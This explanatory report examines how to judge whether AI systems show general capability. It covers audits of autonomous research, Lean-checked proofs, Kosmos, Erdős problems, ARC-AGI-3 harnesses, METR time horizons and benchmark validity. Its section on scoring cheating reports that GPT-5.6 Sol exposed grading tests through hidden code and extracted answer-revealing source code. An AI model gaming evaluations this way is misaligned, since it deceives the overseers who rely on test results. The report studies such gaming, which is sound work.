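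Neither measure comes close to showing that a machine did research unaided. OpenAI's system works on tasks that people have already defined, and people remain in charge of what Claude does even in work that Anthropic's index labels "leads". The measures are most useful for tracking change within one company. Comparing the two companies would make little sense, since OpenAI counts tasks that needed help and Anthropic counts work that Claude led.

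### What an outsider could check

It is easiest to establish what the machine started with. Before a run begins, a laboratory could publish a digital fingerprint of the instructions, software and plan. This is a short code calculated from the files, and altering them would change it. The code reveals nothing about the project, but an auditor who later receives the files can recalculate it to confirm that they are the originals.

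King wants AI scientists to keep complete provenance, a record of where every piece of data and every conclusion came from. To support a claim of autonomy, this record should include every message a person sent and every run the team started. The model's provider can help check the record, because its own records show which model ran and how often. If a team reports one run and the provider's records show 40, the auditor can ask about the other 39.

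Once auditors have a list of the human messages, they can adapt Gate 3 to test how much each one mattered. They would return the agent to the moment before a message, then run 30 copies that receive the message and 30 that receive only "continue". If 25 of the first group and 24 of the second reach the result, the message hardly mattered. If 25 of the first group but only 2 of the second reach it, the person who wrote the message deserves much of the credit.

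The Copenhagen dispute needs different evidence. The researchers there could give an auditor their dated conversations with Claude, and Anthropic could let the same auditor search its training data and the files the agents could open. The auditor could also ask the model, without giving it any DNA data or tools, what lies next to the enzyme in these viruses. If the model described the repeats, and a model that predates the conversations didn't, that would be strong evidence of a leak. If the model didn't describe them, that would be weaker evidence against a leak, because a model may fail to state something that still influences which leads it follows.

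Outsiders could check the laboratories' own measures by sampling. To estimate a share of around 26% to within 5 percentage points, an auditor needs a random sample of about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.26 \times 0.74}{0.05^2} \approx 296$$

tasks, where 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. Two experienced researchers could rate each task separately, without seeing the model's rating, and their disagreements would show how clear the word "leads" is. The work would take a few weeks. The harder part is access, because the tasks are commercial secrets, and the company would have to let the auditor draw the sample instead of choosing it.

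## Can the result be shown to be correct, new and important?

Even if auditors establish that a machine did all the work itself, its result may be wrong, already known or unimportant. Each fault needs a different check. Suppose a machine reports that a pinch of salt makes a certain glue hold better underwater. A technician can test this in an afternoon. Checking whether it is new requires a search through patents and old trade journals. Its importance depends on how many people need to glue things underwater, which may not be clear for years.

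### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians have the best check for correctness. They can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts covering 372 families of related results. The company had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others.

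In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still mentioned only three withdrawals, and reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs.

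If each family has one main result, about 216 main results have no Lean proof. Even at a 5% error rate, about 11 of these would be wrong, and nobody would know which. An expert who spent a week on each would need more than four years to check them all. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant but only one with a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That seems sensible, since other people still have to do most of the work of checking the rest.

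### What a Lean proof leaves out

A Lean proof can be right even when the written proof beside it is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. They wanted to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and they deliberately wrote a faulty proof that relies on

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x-1)(x+1)^2$$

At x = 0 the left side is 1 and the right side is −1, so the factorization is wrong. The correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When Bastounis and his colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to put the faulty argument into Lean, it used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might think the original argument was sound.

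They found a similar mismatch in a much more famous proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had shown that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 hours were spent formalising and checking it. According to the written paper, one step requires information about m + 4 derivatives of one function to control m derivatives of another. The Lean version requires m + 5, so it proves something weaker by a different route.

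Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text into Lean. People can still compare an individual paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

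How much the mismatch matters depends on what the test is for. The Lean proof is enough to show that the machine found a true theorem, but somebody has to read the paper to judge whether the machine can explain why the theorem is true, as Kitano's second goal requires. According to Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, one mathematician tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and told a colleague he would have binned it as a journal editor.

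A Lean proof can also prove the wrong theorem. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed that a model had solved part of another Millennium problem by proving the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private at first and released the Lean code in November. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a blog hosted by Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that OpenAI proved only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the problem accepts that kind only if the solver also proves further properties.

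This is one angry critic's reading, but an expert can compare the theorem with the official wording in far less time than reading 1,147 pages would take. The committee's checks wouldn't settle the matter because, according to the same blog's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, they mainly confirm that the code agrees with OpenAI's written claims.

Problem writers can make the same mistake. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, rejected one famous conjecture because the version it had followed trivially from the continuum hypothesis, an assumption about infinite sets that the standard axioms can't prove or disprove.

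### Claims about the world

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, produces claims that the proof checker Lean cannot verify, such as explanations of why cooling protects a mouse's brain from injury. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective. It then works for up to 12 hours, analysing the data and reading papers, and writes reports in which every statement cites either its code or a publication.

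In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The experts couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
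| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The overall figure of 79.4% hides the most important weakness. A discovery usually consists of an interpretation, and those were right only slightly more than half the time. If a conclusion needs one statement of each type, and errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is

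$$0.855 \times 0.821 \times 0.579 \approx 0.41$$

Nineteen interpretations is a small sample, so the true accuracy could be between about 36% and 77%. The system also dates from November 2025, and newer systems may do better.

In one run, Kosmos's interpretation went further than its data. It found that the cooled brains contained more of certain nucleotides, which are building blocks of RNA, and concluded that the brains were recycling old material instead of making nucleotides from scratch. But the dataset recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, and Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that this couldn't show which process was responsible.

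Physical experiments don't remove this difficulty, because someone still has to work out what the experiment produced. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robotic laboratory called A-Lab made dozens of inorganic compounds, but other researchers later questioned how it had identified them.

### Whether somebody already knew

In a rediscovery test such as Yin's, the examiners know the correct answer, but the test may be contaminated. The answer may have been in the machine's training data, the machine may look it up during the test, or the question may contain a strong hint. The first form of contamination is the hardest to rule out, as in the Copenhagen dispute.

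Mitchener and colleagues dealt with this partly by using unpublished findings. Kosmos couldn't have read the cooling study's conclusions, because the study hadn't been published when Kosmos received its data. Kosmos's estimates of how much the 15 top substances had changed matched the original ones almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), but both analyses used the same data, so the match mainly shows that Kosmos calculated correctly. Kosmos also identified nucleotides as central to the finding, which is more interesting, though the scientists had already told it to look for chemical changes that might explain the protection.

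Kosmos also rediscovered a published finding. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos didn't access the publication during the run, but its language model could already have learned the result.

Problems that are still open avoid most of this, because a model can't have memorised an answer that doesn't exist. But some problems are listed as open only because the list's maintainer hasn't seen a solution. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, it had actually found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, didn't know about. This was a useful literature search, but not evidence that GPT-5 could solve the problems.

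A theorem can also be new even if its main ideas are old. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results from Astra. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in high-dimensional spaces. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says its central argument came from a 2016 paper he co-wrote, and that OpenAI hadn't properly credited it. Another result answered a long-standing question about groups, a basic kind of algebraic structure, by combining ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes Astra's strength as patience in assembling puzzle pieces rather than any profound leap.

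I think this is still good evidence of mathematical ability. Every specialist had had access to the two papers for years, and apparently none had combined them. A student who did so would deserve a doctorate, provided she cited the papers. The missing citations are a failure of scholarship, which examiners should mark separately. Examiners who want evidence of invention, such as the step Einstein took in 1907, would need to find a result whose main idea isn't in the literature, and only specialists can judge that.

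A model can also get existing ideas from people who haven't published them. Two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the most careful attempt so far to test for correctness, novelty and importance together. Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and that he considered significant and difficult. The AI system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, with no internet access, a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

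Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various setups, and it solved three more. The table covers every attempt at the five problems.

| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
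|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, the kind of reliability that robust AGI requires. It solved the other three in four of ten attempts, and each of those successes cost more than the $300 limit. Another 172 attempts, covering most of the remaining problems, all failed. The 3% score therefore fairly describes what Astra achieves for $300 a problem, but it understates what Astra can do with more money and more attempts.

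The table also shows why a laboratory should report its failures. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five solutions to significant open problems. Counting only the successful attempts would put the total for all five at a few thousand dollars at most. OpenAI gave a total token cost of $2,000 for its ten results in August, but that figure is comparable with Epoch's total only if it includes the problems Astra failed to solve. Sutherland makes a similar complaint about the 722 manuscripts and wants OpenAI to publish the list of problems its model failed to solve.

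A model that fails Epoch's test might have had the right idea but run out of money while formalising it. The proof that resolved another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the paper could cite.

Contamination will also return as people publish solutions. Epoch plans to remove problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest, which should work as long as enough problems remain.

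### Who decides that a result matters

Bloom decided which problems were important before any machine tried them. Kirgis and colleagues used a similar idea in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) for research in AI, where no computer can mark the answer. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results.

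The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. A partial repeat with a different model had a similar outcome. This is one of the better designs for judging importance, because a model couldn't have read the answers and the graders knew the questions better than anyone.

But two papers is a small sample, and the authors may have preferred answers that resembled their own. They had presumably worked on the questions for much longer than six days. Kirgis and colleagues could improve the comparison by giving a few doctoral students the same six days, then asking the authors to grade everything without knowing who wrote it.

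Peer review usually gives a less informed verdict. Sakana AI's AI Scientist is a system that thinks of ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments and writes the papers. In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), Yamada and colleagues describe submitting three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. One received scores high enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it as they had agreed with the organisers. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, according to a 2026 paper on the system by Lu and colleagues. At that rate, three ordinary submissions have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance:

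$$1 - (1 - 0.7)^3 \approx 0.97$$

So the trial shows that the AI Scientist could write a passable workshop paper, but not that the paper contained an important result, which workshop reviewers don't usually require.

A more selective venue would set a higher standard, but its decisions would still depend partly on chance. In 2021, NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. A developer who keeps submitting borderline papers will therefore get some accepted by luck. Kirgis and colleagues describe blind peer review as overstretched. That strain will get worse if machines can write hundreds of papers in a month.

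Prizes are more selective but often very slow. Peter Higgs predicted a new particle in 1964 and shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2013, after experiments had found it. AlphaFold's developers waited only about four years, but even that is a long time in AI. By the time a committee honours a discovery, the company may have withdrawn the model that made it. OpenAI, for example, has already withdrawn GPT-4.5.

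Developers sometimes measure the amount of work instead. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that one Kosmos run does about 4.1 months of an expert's research. An average run reads 1,500 papers, at 15 minutes each, and performs 166 data analyses, at two hours each. That makes

$$\frac{1{,}500 \times 0.25 + 166 \times 2}{174} \approx 4.1$$

months of 174 working hours. But the total would be the same if all 1,500 papers were irrelevant. Academic groups who worked with Kosmos gave a higher estimate, of about six months, for how long its findings would have taken them. This at least concerns the findings, though collaborators have some reason to be generous.

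Choosing an important question is also part of research, and King thinks people are still better at it. The 722 manuscripts may be a partial exception. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or so contrary to what experts expected. OpenAI didn't answer a question about this. If it did pose them, a list of the questions the model proposed would be the most informative thing OpenAI could publish, because mathematicians could then judge how many were worth asking.

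### Where automatic checks stop

Ding and colleagues argue that people can audit a machine's discoveries most easily when an external check, rather than the machine's own judgement, decides what counts as success. They examined 24 research systems, mostly in computing. Twenty had released their code, but only nine had released the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run, and only nine reported how they checked that a result was new. Ding and colleagues call this the verification gap. They warn that the people who classified the systems agreed less often about novelty than about released files, so the count of systems that reported a novelty check is less reliable.

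The evidence on correctness mostly supports them. Experts can rely on a theorem once Lean has checked it, but they rejected many of Kosmos's interpretations. The Yang–Mills dispute shows that the usefulness of an automatic check depends on the statement being checked, and a person still has to decide whether that statement answers the original question.

Software can check whether a result is new by searching for an earlier paper that contains it, but the search can miss one, as Bloom's list shows. No automatic check exists for importance, so Epoch needed Bloom to judge it, and Kirgis and colleagues needed the original authors.

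This is a problem for anyone who uses research as an indicator of general capability. Developers can train a model on millions of problems that a computer marks instantly, so models are likely to improve fastest at the research that is easiest to verify. A proof of a famous conjecture may therefore be the most trustworthy result a machine can produce, but still be weak evidence that the machine could explain what happened in a cooled mouse brain. As with AlphaEvolve, the remedy is to include some problems that nobody can score automatically.

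## Does success on either test predict ability elsewhere?

Treating a convincing conversation or a new theorem as a sign of a machine's general capability assumes that success at one task predicts success at others. A law firm may make the same kind of inference when it hires a graduate who has only studied history, because people who write good history essays usually learn law quickly. The firm can check this belief against decades of earlier graduates, but the record for machines is much shorter.

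### Whether abilities rise together

People who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. To study why, psychologists use factor analysis to look for hidden quantities, or factors, that would explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. A single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

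Language models show the same pattern more strongly. Krakauer compared 19 models on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, and one factor explained 90% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found about 66% for 591 models on 12 benchmarks.

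These figures aren't quite comparable. Krakauer used principal component analysis. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), this method doesn't separate a model's ability from the quirks of individual benchmarks, such as an awkward answer format. With five benchmarks, it would attribute 20% of the variation to the leading factor even if the scores were unrelated. But all three results are high enough that someone who knows only that a model is good at competition mathematics can make a decent guess about its coding ability.

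*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a general factor, but some benchmarks remained correlated after accounting for it. For example, models that did unusually well on a test of common sense, given their general level, tended to do worse on a test of truthfulness. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive, which seems right, because scores can be correlated without a single underlying ability causing it.

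One reason they might do so is that newer models are better at everything. Suppose four models from 2023 score either 20 or 30 in mathematics and either 20 or 30 in law, with one model for each combination. Four models from 2025 score 70 or 80 in each subject, again with one for each combination. Within either year, knowing a model's mathematics score doesn't help anyone guess its law score. But each year's average is 25 points from the overall average, while each model is only 5 points from the average for its year, so the correlation across all eight models is

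$$r = \frac{25^2}{25^2 + 5^2} \approx 0.96$$

and one factor explains 98% of the variation.

Krakauer recognises this problem and also analyses shorter periods, using four benchmarks. The leading factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next few months, and 64% among four from September 2024 onwards, when companies began releasing models that work through long chains of reasoning. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and the leading factor would explain at least a third of the variation among them even if the scores were random. A fall would still make sense, because extra training in reasoning may improve a model's mathematics much more than its general knowledge.

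### A system trained for one test

All these correlations come from general-purpose models, whose developers want them to do well at many things. The correlations may not hold for a system built only to pass one of the tests. Similarly, fast cars in a showroom tend to be comfortable because people who pay for speed usually want comfort too, but a dragster is faster and uncomfortable because its builders cared only about speed.

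A machine trained only to pass a Turing test could score very well on it and have very little ability elsewhere, much as AlphaFold excels at predicting protein structures but can do little else. This could happen even if high scores and broad ability go together in every model on sale today.

Success on a short Turing test can be a weak predictor of other abilities. In San Diego, ELIZA slightly outscored GPT-4o. Mitropolsky and colleagues designed an imitation game between models, and its results matched standard benchmarks much more closely, but nobody had trained those models to play it. The researchers discuss whether the game could eventually become a training objective, with imitators and judges improving against each other. Models trained this way could keep getting better at the game without improving at anything else.

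No comparable figures seem to exist for autonomous research, because so few systems have attempted whole projects under the same conditions.

### One model with two scores

Even general-purpose models can perform unevenly across tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model has reached the limit of what the test can measure. But in the same month, Astra scored only 62.7% on a set of small puzzle games, all of which people can solve.

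The games are from ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's puzzles. The player gets an unfamiliar turn-based game with no instructions, and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it tried the games on about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles.

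ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses. The standard one keeps only the notes the model writes from one move to the next. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table shows Astra's scores at each setting for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
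| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The two setups differ a bit like a chess player who stays at the board and one who has to leave the room after every move and return with only a few notes. The second player may be just as good at chess, but also has to take good notes.

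People compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits it made this mistake. On the standard harness, which was used for Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also needed fewer actions than a typical successful human player on 96% of levels. This is better evidence of quick learning than the score alone, because a machine that solved the games by trying everything would need many more actions. The action count only partly answers Chollet's objection that developers can produce skill through practice, because it leaves out what Astra learned in training.

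ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike a decision such as whether a business should move to Leeds.

### Whether the harness belongs to the system

The software around a model, called a harness, should count as part of what is tested, even though other people wrote it. A model can't play a long game without some kind of harness, and the standard one erases the model's memory between steps, a limitation few users would choose.

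OpenAI made a similar case before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was puzzled that Sol had solved a long-standing mathematical problem but did so badly on these games. Keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing long conversations tripled its score. With these settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

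A good enough harness can hide the differences between models, so a near-perfect score with a chosen harness may not even show which model is better. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, says Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% officially. This is the vendor's own claim, and the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

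A harness should count as part of the system if the developers finalize it before they see the test and use the same one for every task. Keeping a model's reasoning from one step to the next would help with almost any long task, so there is a strong case for including it. But if an engineer writes a maze solver because the test contains a maze, the engineer has done part of the task for the system.

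It's different if the machine writes the maze solver itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a third harness that let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a pathfinding program, then added combat rules and a model of the guards' patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. This is good evidence that Astra can adapt, but the human players had no such tools, so their results aren't comparable with Astra's in this trial.

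Anyone who certifies a pass should therefore name both the model and the harness. If a company's chatbot passes a two-hour Turing test with one harness, and the same model does research with another, no single system has passed both tests. Testers should also report how far the score falls with a simpler harness, as ASI-Bench does when it removes guidance. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. That seems a fair requirement for robust AGI, because people often have to work with imperfect tools.

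### How long a task, and how often

A model's success rate usually falls as its tasks get longer. The non-profit METR measures this by giving models software tasks and timing skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that rate is 80%.

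Task length here means the time a human needs to complete the task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against confusing it with how long the model can keep running. A model with a two-hour horizon might need only five minutes for a task that takes a human two hours.

The two horizons can be very different. For GPT-5, METR's original estimates were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform*. If success follows a standard S-shaped curve, these two points give

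$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/137)^{0.815}}$$

where t is the human's time in minutes. The curve reaches 95% for tasks of just under four minutes and 99% for tasks of about 30 seconds. An assistant who needs two hours for a job and gets it wrong half the time is not much use unless somebody can cheaply check the result.

The figures for very short tasks are rough, because difficulty for models doesn't rise smoothly with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than those that take two minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

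METR's collection also has few long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. Estimates for the strongest models depend heavily on their results on those 31 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on several of them.

### Three ways to score cheating

When METR (2026) tested Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model tested with the same harness. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark the final answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

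| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest of three estimates puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The middle estimate's range extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

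METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is the right rule for an indicator of robust AGI because someone who asks for the load on a bridge wants a correct calculation, not a number found in an examiner's files. But the rule may understate Sol's ability, since Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat, or overstate it if METR missed some of the cheating. Repeating the tasks after closing the loopholes would be more informative than arguing over which row of the table to use.

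METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. It believes Sol's abilities weren't far beyond those of other leading models.

### From test tasks to real work

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November 2026, updates METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

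In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's employees didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Researchers may judge proposals for their own work harshly. But deciding which experiment is worth running is close to what autonomous research requires, so failure here matters more than the ability to complete coding tasks that are a few hours longer.

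A general score can predict which of two models will do better without showing whether either is good enough for a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the everyday work of Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks.

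In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a similar gap using data from inside AI companies. He puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons others predict from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who may be new to the problem, whereas an employee who knows the company's code can be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the task lengths predicted from the benchmarks would be three or four times too long. Naam's adjustment is his own estimate, and companies may use AI for unusually messy tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Still, a machine with an eight-hour horizon on METR's tasks may not be able to replace someone for a working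 day.

Testing a model several times on each question also reveals more than its average score does. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions on a spreadsheet analysis test correctly on all five attempts. Its average score could therefore be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. A user could work around consistent failures by learning which questions to avoid. Occasional mistakes are harder to manage, because any answer might be wrong.

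### What it takes for a test to be valid

A test is valid to the degree that its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. A high score on a spelling test, for example, may be good evidence that someone can spell but poor evidence that they can write well.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% included any evidence of validity, and 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate, because the review covers conference papers up to 2024 and pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on how to classify them.

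Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that keeps the arithmetic simple because students sit it without calculators. A model's score on this exam may be a poor guide to how well it handles larger numbers, even if every question is correct and the model has never seen any of them.

A Turing test and autonomous research both have face validity, meaning that they look like reasonable measures of general capability. Whether they cover enough of the relevant abilities depends on the judge's questions and on the choice of research project. They also shouldn't measure irrelevant things, as a Turing test does if a machine can score higher by making typing errors.

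Predictive validity matters most for an indicator of AGI, but nobody seems to have tested it for either a full-length Turing test or autonomous research. Researchers would need to test a range of systems, then give the same systems a set of unfamiliar jobs and see whether those that passed did better. The jobs could resemble Epoch's, as long as developers didn't know about them in advance. Some of the systems should be deliberately specialised, because a study of only general-purpose models couldn't show whether a specialised system can pass the test and still do badly at other work.

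Such a study would have trouble finding enough systems. If it used 26, as Fithian's analysis did, and found a correlation of 0.5 between test scores and job performance, the 95% range for the true correlation would run from about 0.14 to 0.74. The test could then be anything from nearly useless to very good at predicting performance. The range should be wider still, because several models from one company are hardly independent.

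### How much a pass should change a belief

Without a study like this, anyone interpreting a pass has to guess how often weaker systems would also pass. Suppose 200 of 1,000 systems have general capability, so an observer gives each system a 20% chance of having it before any test. Suppose also that 80% of the capable systems pass each test. The table compares an easy test, which 40% of the other 800 pass, with a hard one, which 5% of them pass.

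| Test | Capable systems that pass | Other systems that pass | Chance that a system that passes is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 160 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 33% |
| Hard | 160 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 80% |

Now suppose the 200 systems that passed the hard test take a second one. As with the San Diego group's tiers, the two results may not be independent, because whatever got the 40 weaker systems through the first test may help them again. For example, having read an enormous amount could help with both a conversation about familiar subjects and a well-documented research problem. Suppose that 90% of the remaining capable systems pass the second test, along with 50% of the weaker ones. That leaves 144 capable systems and 20 others, so the chance that one of them is capable is

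$$\frac{144}{144 + 20} \approx 88\%$$

The second test may have cost millions of pounds, and it has raised the estimate by only eight points.

A second test would be much more useful if the 40 weaker systems were likely to fail it. If those systems passed the first test by relying on what they had read, the examiners could set a problem they had invented, which would take several weeks to work on and have rules that change halfway through. If only 5% of the weaker systems passed, 144 capable systems and two weaker ones would remain, and the estimate would rise to about 99%.

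The 5% is the hardest figure to establish. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of weaker systems can pass, researchers would need to test 59 of them, chosen independently, and see every one fail:

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

Examiners would also need other evidence that these systems lacked general capability, such as poor results on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

Even then, the figure would apply only to systems like those 59. If developers started training systems for the test and the rate of false passes rose from 5% to 40%, the hard test would be no better than the easy one. Researchers therefore need to test systems that skilled developers have trained specifically to pass, and repeat the measurement as training methods improve.
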